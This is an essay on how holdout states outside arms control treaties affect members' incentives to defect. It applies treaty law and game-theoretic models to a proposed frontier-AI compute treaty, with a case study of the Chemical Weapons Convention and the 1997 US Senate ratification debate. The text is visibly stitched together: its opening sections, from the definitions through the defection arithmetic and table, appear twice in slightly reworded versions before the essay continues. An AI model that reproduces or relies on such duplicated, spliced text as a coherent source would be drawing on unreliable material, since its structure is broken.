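# States outside arms control treaties, and the danger that one of them gains a decisive lead in AI

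## What it means to be outside a treaty, and why members may want to leave

An arms control treaty is an agreement in which states limit or give up a weapon on condition that others do the same. No state has to join, and some of those that refuse have a use for the weapon. North Korea never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (the NPT), which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Members of such treaties coexist with countries that keep, or could build, the weapons they have renounced, and occasionally a member considers reversing its decision.

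Several researchers have proposed treaties to limit the most advanced AI systems, often by capping the computing power used to train them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China. A few states remain outside it, and their ability to develop such systems is much smaller but not negligible. The worry is that one of these states, free to build what members may not, could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals before they can respond. If that could happen, the reasons that kept countries in older treaties might not be enough to keep them in an AI treaty.

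A party to a treaty is a state that has ratified or acceded to it and so has a legal duty to obey it. Newspapers tend to call every party a signatory, which is less exact. A holdout is a state that is not a party and has, or could build, what the treaty forbids. This definition excludes countries with neither the weapon nor the means to make it, because they can stay outside for decades without anyone minding much.

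### Four kinds of outsider

International lawyers call a state that never signs a treaty a third state, and the treaty places no new obligations on it. India, Pakistan and Israel are third states to the NPT.

Others sign but do not ratify. A signature usually announces an intention to join, and the state is bound by the treaty only once it ratifies, that is, formally consents to it. Until then, the state has a light obligation under Article 18 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), the treaty that governs other treaties. It must refrain from acts that would defeat the object and purpose of the treaty it has signed, but it can end this obligation by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and later announced that it would not ratify.

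A state may also join a treaty and then withdraw. Once its notice period ends, its legal position is much the same as that of a country that never signed, at least if the other parties accept the withdrawal, which they do not always do. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, but, as Finke notes, many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as in violation of the treaty.

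The last kind of outsider is a state that remains a party to the treaty and accepts all its duties, but cheats. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation as president of Russia.

The weapons may look the same to a neighbour in all four cases, but the legal remedies differ greatly. Oddly, the neighbour has the most recourse against a member that cheats in secret and the least against a state that never signed and arms openly.

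### What the law lets a party do about a holdout

The Vienna Convention's rule on outsiders, Article 34, is a single sentence: without its consent, a third state gets neither obligations nor rights from a treaty. Article 35 adds that the third state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. There is one way round this. Under Article 38 a treaty's rule can also bind outsiders if it has become a rule of customary international law, the body of law that grows out of what states generally do and accept as binding. A holdout that arms against such a custom breaks international law. It still does not break the treaty. (The Vienna Convention has outsiders of its own, but this causes less trouble than one might expect, since much of it, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains, wrote down customary rules that already bound states.)

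Parties cannot invoke Article 60, the rule on breach, against a state outside the treaty, because it covers only a material breach "by one of the parties". A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits one, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties may do so if they are unanimous, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty towards the violator. Any other party may also suspend its own obligations entirely if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament treaties fit that description well, since one member's secret arsenal alters the security of all. A holdout's arsenal may alter it just as much, but it gives the parties no right under Article 60,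 so South Korea cannot use the article to suspend the Chemical Weapons Convention in response to North Korea's chemical weapons.

A state's right to leave a treaty depends mostly on what the negotiators wrote into it. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no exit terms, Article 56 presumes that parties cannot leave unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, in which case a party must give twelve months' notice. Under Article 44, a party that wants to drop one limit must usually leave the whole treaty.

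Arms control treaties have usually let members leave through a supreme interests clause. Finke's survey of earlier agreements found this clause in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, both between Washington and Moscow, and similar wording in the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. A party may withdraw, after notice, if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have put its supreme interests in jeopardy. Another party need not have caused the events, so an arms buildup by a state outside the treaty can qualify. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 citing terrorists and rogue states, none of them parties to it. Some treaties are harder to leave. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a party must give twelve months' notice, and one that is in an armed conflict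 stays bound until the conflict ends, so a government can't leave when it would most want to.

A rarer device is the escalator clause, which the naval powers put in their 1936 treaty. If a state outside the treaty exceeds its limits, the clause lets parties exceed them too, after giving notice, without leaving the treaty.

Where a treaty has neither clause, a party can invoke changed circumstances under Article 62, but the conditions are hard to meet. The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. Finke suggests that a non-signatory with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories would probably satisfy the article. That may be right, but two of the conditions are obstacles.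 The danger is difficult to call unforeseen, because researchers are describing it before anyone has drafted the treaty. A non-signatory's progress also leaves the extent of the party's obligations unchanged, even if it makes them much more dangerous to keep.

The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, the party must notify the others and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they have not found one after twelve months, any of them may start a conciliation procedure. Under Article 45, a state loses the plea if it knew the facts and by its conduct accepted that the treaty remained in force, so a party that has stayed in the treaty for twenty years next to an armed state outside it cannot suddenly cite that state as grounds for leaving.

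### The argument for defection, in four premises

Defection is a party's return to the forbidden activity, whether by lawful withdrawal, by an escape clause or by secret violation. The existence of a holdout is not yet an argument for it. Four premises have to hold:

1. The holdout can get the weapon.
2. The weapon would do the party great harm.
3. A response in kind, in which the party acquires the same weapon, would reduce that harm by more than permitted responses would. Permitted responses are the means that the treaty allows, such as defences, alliances, other weapons or sanctions.
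4. The gain exceeds the cost of defecting.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let p be the chance that the holdout gets the weapon, and L the loss to the party if it then does nothing. Permitted responses remove a share s of that loss, and a response in kind removes a share d. A party that stays in the treaty expects to lose p × L × (1 − s). A party that defects expects to lose p × L × (1 − d), and on top of that it pays C, the cost of defecting, whether or not the holdout ever gets the weapon. Defection is the better choice only if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

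p × L × (d − s) > C

Besides the price of the weapon, the cost C includes the sanctions and lost trust that follow, the end of any inspections that the party relied on, and the chance that other members also leave and possibly become armed neighbours.

The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the test behaves.

| Case | p | L | d | s | C | p × L × (d − s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
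| Likely weapon, good defences | 0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 10 | 4.5 | Stay |
| Unlikely weapon, ruinous and hard to defend against | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 | Leave |
| The same ruinous weapon, with the holdout denied key inputs | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10 | 6 | Stay |

In the top row, the holdout will almost certainly get the weapon, but the party should still stay in the treaty. Its defences already remove 80 percent of the harm, and a matching weapon would remove 85 percent. Its expected loss is 18 if it stays and 23.5 if it leaves. Even if p were 1, the party should stay, because the gain from a matching weapon would be only 5. The argument for leaving most often fails in this way, I suspect because people naturally compare a response in kind with doing nothing, rather than with existing defences.

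## What it means to be outside a treaty, and why members may want to leave

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit a weapon or give it up, on condition that others do the same. No state has to join, and some of those that refuse have a use for the weapon. North Korea never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (the NPT), which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Members of such treaties live alongside countries that have, or could build, the weapon they have given up, and occasionally a member considers reversing its decision.

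Several researchers have proposed treaties to limit the most advanced AI systems, for instance by capping the computing power used to train them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China, while a few states with a much smaller but not negligible ability to develop such systems remain outside it. The worry is that one of those states, not bound by the limits, could gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals before they can respond. If that could happen, the reasons that kept countries in older treaties might not be enough to keep them in an AI treaty.

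A party to a treaty is a state that has ratified or acceded to it and so has a legal duty to obey it. Newspapers tend to call every party a signatory, which is less exact. A holdout is a state that is not a party and has, or could build, what the treaty forbids. This definition excludes countries with neither the weapon nor the means to make it, because they can stay outside a treaty for decades without anyone minding much.

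### Four kinds of outsider

Some states never sign a given treaty. International lawyers call them third states, and the treaty places no obligations on them. India, Pakistan and Israel are third states to the NPT.

Others sign a treaty but do not ratify it. A signature usually announces an intention, and the full legal duty begins only when the state ratifies the treaty, or formally consents to it. Until then, a state that has signed subject to ratification has a lighter obligation under Article 18 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, 1980), the treaty that governs other treaties. It must refrain from acts that would defeat the signed treaty's object and purpose, but it can end this obligation by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States, for example, signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and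 later announced that it would not ratify it.

A state may also join a treaty and then withdraw. Once its notice period ends, it has much the same legal position as a country that never signed, at least if the other parties accept its withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, but, as Finke notes, many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as in violation of the treaty.

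The last kind of state is outside a treaty only in practice, because it remains a party and accepts all the duties but cheats. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention while it ran a secret weapons programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation as president of Russia.

The weapons may look the same to a neighbour in all four cases, but the neighbour's legal remedies are very different. Oddly, it has the most recourse against a member that cheats by hiding the weapon, and the least against a state that never signed and arms openly.

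### What the law lets a party do about a holdout

The Vienna Convention's rule on outsiders, Article 34, is a single sentence: without its consent, a third state gets neither obligations nor rights from a treaty. Article 35 adds that the third state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. There is one way round this. Under Article 38 a treaty's rule can also bind outsiders if it has become a rule of customary international law, the body of law that grows out of what states generally do and accept as binding. A holdout that arms against such a custom breaks international law. It still does not break the treaty. (The Vienna Convention has outsiders of its own, but this causes less trouble than one might expect, since much of it, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains, wrote down customary rules that already bound states.)

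What a party may do next depends on that point, because Article 60, the rule on breach, covers only a material breach "by one of the parties". A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may then terminate or suspend the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty towards the violator. Any other party may also suspend its own obligations entirely if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament treaties fit that description, since one member's secret arsenal alters the security of all. A holdout's arsenal may alter it just as much, but it gives the parties no right under Article 60. For example, North Korea is outside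 the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its chemical weapons don't entitle South Korea to suspend the convention under that article.

A party's right to leave a treaty depends mostly on what the negotiators wrote into it. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit terms, Article 56 lets a party leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give twelve months' notice. Under Article 44, a party that wants to drop one limit must in most cases leave the whole treaty.

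Arms control treaties usually include a supreme interests clause, which lets a party withdraw, after notice, if "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty covers threaten its most vital interests. Finke's survey of earlier agreements found this clause in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, both between Washington and Moscow, and similar ones in the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. The clause does not require another party to have caused the events, so an arms buildup by a state outside the treaty can qualify. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 citing threats from terrorists and rogue states, none of which were parties to it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons makes withdrawal harder. It requires twelve months' notice, and a party in an armed conflict stays bound until the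 conflict ends, even though that is when a government would most want to leave.

A rarer provision, the escalator clause, lets parties exceed a treaty's limits, after giving notice, if an outside state exceeds them. The parties can do this without leaving the treaty. The naval powers included such a clause in their 1936 treaty.

Where a treaty has neither clause, a party can try the plea of changed circumstances in Article 62. The conditions are hard to meet. The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. Finke suggests that a party could likely meet these conditions if a non-signatory had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. That may be so, but two of the conditions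 pose problems. A danger that researchers describe before anyone has signed the treaty is hard to call unforeseen. And a holdout's progress may make the party's obligations more dangerous to keep, but it does not change their extent.

The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, the party must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, any of them may start a conciliation procedure. Under Article 45, a state loses the plea if it knew the facts and by its conduct accepted that the treaty remained in force, so a party that has tolerated an armed neighbour outside the treaty for twenty years will struggle to invoke it.

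### The argument for defection, in four premises

Defection is a party's return to the forbidden activity, whether by lawful withdrawal, by an escape clause or by secret violation. The existence of a holdout is not yet an argument for it. Four premises have to hold:

1. The holdout can get the weapon.
2. The weapon would do the party great harm.
3. A response in kind, in which the party acquires the same weapon, would reduce that harm by more than permitted responses would. Permitted responses are the means that the treaty allows, such as defences, alliances, other weapons or sanctions.
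4. The gain exceeds the cost of defecting.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let p be the chance that the holdout gets the weapon, and L the loss to the party if it then does nothing. Permitted responses remove a share s of that loss, and a response in kind removes a share d. A party that stays in the treaty expects to lose p × L × (1 − s). A party that defects expects to lose p × L × (1 − d), and on top of that it pays C, the cost of defecting, whether or not the holdout ever gets the weapon. Defection is the better choice only if it brings the smaller total, which simplifies to

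p × L × (d − s) > C

Besides the price of the weapon, the cost C includes the sanctions and lost trust that follow withdrawal, the end of any inspections the party relied on, and the chance that other members leave too, each of which could become a new armed neighbour.

The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the test behaves.

| Case | p | L | d | s | C | p × L × (d − s) | Result |
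|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely weapon, good defences | 0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 10 | 4.5 | Stay |
| Unlikely weapon, ruinous and hard to defend against | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 | Leave |
| The same ruinous weapon, with key inputs out of the holdout's reach | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10 | 6 | Stay |

With good defences the party should stay, even though the holdout will almost certainly get the weapon. Permitted responses already remove 80 percent of the harm, and a matching weapon would remove 85 percent. The party's expected loss is 18 if it stays and 23.5 if it leaves. Even if the holdout were certain to get the weapon (p = 1), a matching weapon would reduce the loss by only 5 more than permitted responses do, which is too little to justify leaving. The gain should be measured against those responses, because measuring it against doing nothing would put it at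 76.5 and wrongly make the case for leaving look overwhelming.

The ruinous weapon reverses the result. The holdout will probably fail, but permitted responses hardly help if it succeeds, so the expected loss is 45 from staying and 25 from leaving. If the members can keep the necessary machines or materials from the holdout, and so cut its chance of success from 5 percent to 1, the expected loss from staying falls to 9. They could spend up to 16 on that denial and still do better than by leaving. The chance has to fall below about 1.7 percent before the gain from leaving drops below its cost.

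The inequality also leaves out the option of waiting. The party can often wait to see whether the holdout succeeds, and incur C only if it does. Against the ruinous weapon, if a late response worked as well as an early one, waiting would reduce the expected cost from 25 to 15.5. Waiting remains better as long as a late response removes more than about half of the loss, compared with 70 percent for an early one. The choice therefore depends largely on how quickly the holdout could use its weapon and how quickly the party could build its own.

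All of these quantities are hard to estimate, and L is easy to abuse, because someone can set it high enough to justify leaving even when p is tiny. The same standard should therefore apply to C. If the weapon is ruinous in the holdout's hands, it may also be ruinous in the hands of the members who follow the defector out of the treaty, in which case C is far greater than 10.

### How many members a treaty can spare

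Whether others do follow depends partly on whether the treaty is still worth having without the member that left. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, analysed either-or choices, such as whether to obey a common restraint. In the case closest to arms control, each participant does better by ignoring the restraint whatever the others do, yet everyone gains when others observe it. Schelling used k for the size of the smallest group whose members are better off restraining themselves than if nobody did, even when everyone outside the group ignores the restraint. The members will resent the free riders, who do better still. If k equals the whole population, a single holdout is enough to leave the others no better off than if nobody had restrained themselves.

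The effect of outsiders on k varies with the problem. In one of Schelling's examples, a harbour clogs when it holds more than 40 vessels. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to sail only a third of the time, they have 30 vessels in the harbour at once, and the ten free riders bring the total to the limit of 40. With 120 owners, every one of them would have to take part. Whaling can be worse, because if enough ships hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers can gain from their restraint. Outsiders do no such harm with a lighthouse, since a group large enough to share the cost can profit however many others use the light.

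A treaty that spares its members an expensive race among themselves is something like Schelling's lighthouse. A treaty against a weapon with which one outsider could defeat them all is more like his whaling case, where k, the number of members needed for the treaty to benefit them, is out of reach. Schelling assumes identical participants. States differ, but his model can partly account for this by counting a participant with twice the influence, and twice the exposure to others, as two. Counted this way, one well-equipped holdout may outweigh dozens of small members.

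Even if k states would gain from a treaty, they may not join it, and neither may others. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements, so keeping them must be in the members' own interests. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives an example with five countries. Each country that holds back loses 4 but provides a gain of 3 to every country, itself included. A country that holds back alone has a net loss of 1. If two hold back, each gains 2, while the three outsiders each gain 6. No outsider wants to join, because it would gain only 5 as a third member. Neither member wants to leave, because the other would then stop holding back too, and both would get nothing. The treaty therefore settles at two members, although each country would gain 11 if all five joined.

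Members stay in that small treaty because they fear it would collapse if they left. A treaty with more members than it needs lacks this protection, since the others would carry on if one left, and each member can hope to be the one that leaves. In the inequality, C is therefore high when a party's exit would leave the treaty with fewer than k members, and may be much lower otherwise.

Barrett also found that very large treaties of this kind can hold only when countries gain little from them. In another example, 150 countries all cooperate, and each gives up 149 to receive 150. This result is probably too pessimistic for arms control, because Barrett's model is about shared benefits such as a clean atmosphere and assumes that every country would prefer not to cooperate, whatever the others do. But many governments don't want nuclear weapons even if a neighbour has them.

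Negotiators can also change the incentives. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits much of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, to a ban on trade with non-parties in ozone-destroying chemicals and products containing them. The threat brought countries in, and the parties never had to carry it out. Kyoto had no comparable threat. When the United States stayed out, Canada and Japan did not leave, but they made their ratification conditional on a generous accounting of the carbon that their "sinks" absorb. A holdout can thus weaken a treaty even if no member leaves. The Montreal method may be hard to apply to weapons, since Barrett warns that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe.

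In Barrett's theory, cheating adds little to the problem of members leaving. The worst that a member can do by breaking the rules is what it would do if it left, so a treaty that deters exit also deters violation. But the model assumes that every country can see what the others do. A state that arms in secret gains months before anyone responds, and with weapons those months may matter most.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the inspection needed to make an arms deal hold can also make the deal impossible. In its model, one state might arm, and another can respond with arms of its own, sanctions or an attack. A deal would save both states money and risk, but it needs enough inspection to catch cheating, and inspection also reveals other things, such as the weak points of a base. If the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge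 than keep the bargain, no deal is possible. If inspection revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the other state would see a breach at once and be no worse off than with no treaty.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The sites they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials wrongly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. This matters for estimating p, the chance that a holdout gets the weapon, because a government may refuse a treaty out of fear of the inspectors, and its refusal alone is weak evidence that it is arming. Better-designed inspections can sometimes ease that fear. In the 1980s the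 United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it could not accept them on its own soil. It and the Soviet Union settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile plant that could recognise a banned missile without exposing the design of a permitted one.

Coe and Vaynman's result that perfect inspection makes a deal safe applies to two states. If a third state never joins, the members may comply fully with the treaty and still lose ground to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development and finds that two rivals both gain from holding back as long as each still has time to answer a secret advance by the other, but that a rival holding back alone is exposed to the other's progress. Treaty members are similarly exposed to a state outside the treaty, however many members there are.

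## Chemical weapons: North Korea outside, South Korea and the United States inside

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997. Its members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects declared sites, and a member that suspects another can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on its territory. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of such weapons in war, so before 1997 a government could legally stockpile nerve gas.

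The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) counts 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention in mid-August 2025 and four states outside it. Israel signed in January 1993 but has not ratified. North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have not signed. Israel sent six observers to the members' latest annual conference, where its ambassador spoke, and South Sudan sent two. Egyptian diplomats stay in contact with the organisation. North Korea did not formally answer any invitation or attempt at contact all year. South Sudan, independent only since 2011, has no known chemical weapons programme and so is not a holdout in the sense used here.

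### What North Korea has

For more than a decade, South Korea's defence ministry has estimated the North's chemical weapons stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tons. The figure is uncertain because no outside inspector has ever counted the weapons. It also doesn't show how much of the agent is already in shells or how much has spoiled, as impure sarin does in storage.

Outsiders have been badly wrong about closed countries before. In the Congressional Record (1997), Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison described United Nations inspectors who had found no chemical weapons in Iraq but were sure the weapons were there. After the 2003 invasion, American search teams found only munitions left over from before 1991.

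There is better evidence that North Korea can make nerve agents. In February 2017 two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of the North Korean leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died soon afterwards, and the United States formally blamed the North Korean government. But the murder required only a few drops, so it is little evidence of a stockpile of thousands of tons.

American intelligence took the military threat seriously long before that. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, read out a 1996 Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that North Korea could use chemical weapons in an attack on the South to hit forces near the border, suppress allied air power and cut the peninsula off from reinforcements. The Congressional Record shows that Helms then went further than the passage he quoted. He argued that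 with "just a handful" of these weapons, the North could force American aircraft back to Japan, and that the ground forces left behind would be overwhelmed within days.

### Condition 30

Helms was speaking in a debate about whether the United States should join the convention while North Korea and others stayed out. The United States had signed in January 1993, in the last days of George H. W. Bush's presidency, but joining also required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In September 1996 the Clinton administration had a vote cancelled because it seemed likely to lose. The next attempt had a deadline of 29 April 1997. Hungary had supplied the last of the 65 ratifications needed, so the treaty would take effect that day with or without the United States.

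Months of bargaining produced a draft resolution with 33 conditions. The two sides agreed on 28 and left the other five to the full Senate, where only motions to strike were allowed. Under Condition 30, the United States could not complete its ratification until the president certified that all countries with offensive chemical weapons programmes had joined, including Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya, North Korea and China. He also had to certify that every other state sponsor of terrorism had joined. Condition 29 set a similar requirement for Russia, which had the world's largest stockpile.

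Supporters of condition 30 argued that the treaty would disarm only law-abiding countries. On 23 April, the first day of the debate, Helms called the treaty worse than nothing, because it would give Americans a false sense of security while affecting almost none of the governments that threatened them (Congressional Record, 1997). The next day he cited a 1995 Central Intelligence Agency estimate that at least 15 countries had offensive programmes, the most aggressive being those of Iran, Libya and Syria.

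Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, added that the 74 countries that had ratified so far had nothing worth inspecting, so the United States would pay a quarter of the organisation's costs to inspect itself. He wanted the United States to withhold its membership to press the countries that mattered to join. He also read from a letter by Dick Cheney, a former defence secretary, who thought that the states most likely to comply would never be a military threat, and that the dangerous ones would cheat even if they joined.

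These arguments are mostly about the treaty's low benefits. Moore (1997) came closer to the third premise, that a response in kind does something that permitted responses cannot, in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Moore wrote that once the American arsenal was gone, the United States could not credibly deter a chemical attack by threatening to respond in kind, and could only defend itself. Moore also expected the treaty to breed complacency, so that the Pentagon would spend less on masks, suits and detectors, and an enemy would be more tempted to use gas.

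But Moore did not propose keeping the weapons. The paper credits the United States for ending its programme unilaterally, and Helms also told the Senate that the country was destroying its stockpile with or without the convention. Congress had ordered the destruction in 1985. An American law had therefore ended the deterrent Moore regretted losing, and staying out of the treaty would not have brought it back.

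### The reply to the opponents

Joseph Biden, then the senior Democrat on Helms's committee, moved to strike condition 30, arguing mainly that it would let the worst governments decide when the United States could join. Supporters of his motion repeatedly quoted Colin Powell, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who compared the condition to refusing to join NATO because Russia was not in it. John Kerry of Massachusetts challenged the drafters to say that any of the rogue states was about to ratify. Kyl answered that the United States would still decide for itself, joining when it judged that membership had become worthwhile. This is a fair reply to the charge that other governments would hold a veto, but condition 30 as written left no room for such a judgment, because a single state's refusal would have been enough to keep the United States out.

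Of the six named countries, China and Iran joined in 1997, Libya in 2004, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013. North Korea has never joined, so condition 30 would still have kept the United States out in 2025. We can't know whether Kyl's pressure would have brought the others in sooner. Several joined for reasons that had little to do with American membership. Libya was trading its weapons programmes for an end to its isolation, Iraq had a new government after the invasion, and Syria was threatened with American air strikes.

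The supporters' next point was that the treaty cost the United States nothing in arms. Most treaties ask a country to give up some military capability in return for others doing the same. Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico, in the Congressional Record (1997) for the morning of 24 April, pointed out that this one asked for nothing that the country had not already decided to give up. Presidents Reagan, Bush and Clinton had all stood by that decision. (Carrying it out took much longer than anyone in the debate expected. The United States destroyed its last chemical munitions in July 2023.)

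That left the question of how to deter an enemy who still had gas. Biden's answer was overwhelming non-chemical force, and a supporter in the Congressional Record (1997) for 23 April cited the Gulf War of 1991 as proof that it worked. Iraq had chemical weapons but did not fire them at the coalition. This is only one case, and the coalition's leader also had nuclear weapons, so nobody can be sure which threat deterred Saddam Hussein. Biden's own history of gas warfare included a case that supports keeping gas as a deterrent. He said Hitler had refrained from using gas on the battlefield, presumably out of fear of Allied retaliation, and the Allies then had large stocks of gas.

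The conditions that both sides accepted were more cautious than the speeches. In condition 8 the Senate noted that a country that gives up chemical retaliation must rethink how it deters chemical attack, and it called for a review of "negative security assurances", the American promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. "Non-chemical force" could thus include nuclear force, which most members of the convention do not have. In condition 11 the Senate found that American forces and those of key regional allies were inadequately equipped and trained for chemical defence. It told the defence secretary to fix the American shortcomings and to start talks with the allies about theirs. This answered Moore's worry about complacency well, but the Senate was also admitting that the permitted responses were weaker in 1997 than the treaty's supporters had suggested.

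Supporters also argued that the treaty would make it easier to act against countries that stayed out. On 23 April, Biden gave the example of the United States bombing a chemical weapons plant in Libya, if Libya never joined. He said that the world would at least stay silent, and would probably approve, if the United States was a member, but that there was no chance of this if it was not. In the Congressional Record he called the treaty a "moral, if not legal" basis for such a strike, which was about right. Some speakers claimed that the convention would make the holdouts' programmes illegal, which was too strong, since it does not bind non-parties. An editorial in the *Weekly Standard*, which opponents had printed in the record, argued that the treaty would instead make a president less likely to bomb anything, because he would have to hand the evidence to international lawyers and wait.

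Later events only partly support Biden. In 2006 the United Nations Security Council ordered North Korea to abandon all its weapons of mass destruction, so its chemical arsenal is now illegal under the UN Charter, though not under the convention. In 2013 the United States threatened to bomb Syria, which had not joined the convention, and Syria joined within weeks. But the threat was a response to the killing of civilians with sarin near Damascus, not to Syria's possession of chemical weapons, and Britain's Parliament voted against taking part.

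### The vote and Clinton's promise

The Senate struck condition 30 by 71 votes to 29 on the afternoon of 24 April. That evening it approved the treaty by 74 to 26, seven votes more than it needed. The resolution no longer contained the five disputed conditions but kept the 28 agreed ones, which Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* summarises. Five senators who had voted to keep condition 30 then voted for the treaty without it. One of them was Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, who thought the country would be "marginally better off" inside the treaty and worried about the credibility of two presidents' commitments.

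Lott had also received a letter from Clinton that day. It dealt with two articles of the convention that the opponents especially disliked. Article X provides for help with chemical defence to members that come under attack or threat, and Article XI encourages trade in permitted chemicals between members. Critics feared that Iran would use the first to study Western protective equipment and the second to supply its weapons factories. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) prints the letter in full. Clinton named three circumstances that could lead to withdrawal:

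- Members use Article X to justify sharing defensive equipment or information, and this compromises American protective gear so badly that US forces can no longer fight properly in a chemical environment.
- Members use Article XI to justify transfers that make it impossible to certify that the Australia Group, a club of 30 countries that coordinate their export controls on chemicals, still works.
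- Members make transfers under either article that endanger US security by spreading chemical weapons.

In any of these cases, Clinton would treat the transfers as "extraordinary events" under the treaty's supreme interests clause and, after consulting Congress, "be prepared to withdraw". Lott told the Senate that the president had said he would withdraw, which is a firmer commitment than the one in the letter. Conrad Burns of Montana, who voted no, thought one could argue both sides from the letter alone.

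None of the three circumstances involves a state outside the treaty. North Korea could have doubled its stockpile without triggering any of them, although the withdrawal clause would have let a president cite that too. The resolution's conditions also focus on members. If a member's violation lasts more than a year, condition 13 requires the president to ask the Senate whether it still supports staying in. After days of speeches about rogue states that had not joined, the Senate and the president named in advance only problems within the treaty as possible reasons to leave.

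Cheating by members was probably the right thing to worry about. Opponents of the convention had warned about Russia's new nerve agents, known as Novichok, and in 2018 Britain accused Russia of using one against a former spy in Salisbury. OPCW investigators found that Syria kept using chemical weapons against its own people after joining. Even so, no member responded by leaving the convention or making chemical weapons of its own. Britain and its allies expelled Russian diplomats, and Western governments imposed sanctions on both countries, all of which was permitted.

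### Trade restrictions on non-parties

The negotiators expected some countries to stay out of the convention, and they put those countries at a disadvantage. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a few of the ingredients used in the last stage of making them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some industrial uses that can also go into weapons. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

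Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-parties. The ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them began in April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. Members may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party, but only if it supplies an end-use certificate, in which it states what the chemicals are for and promises that nobody will pass them on.

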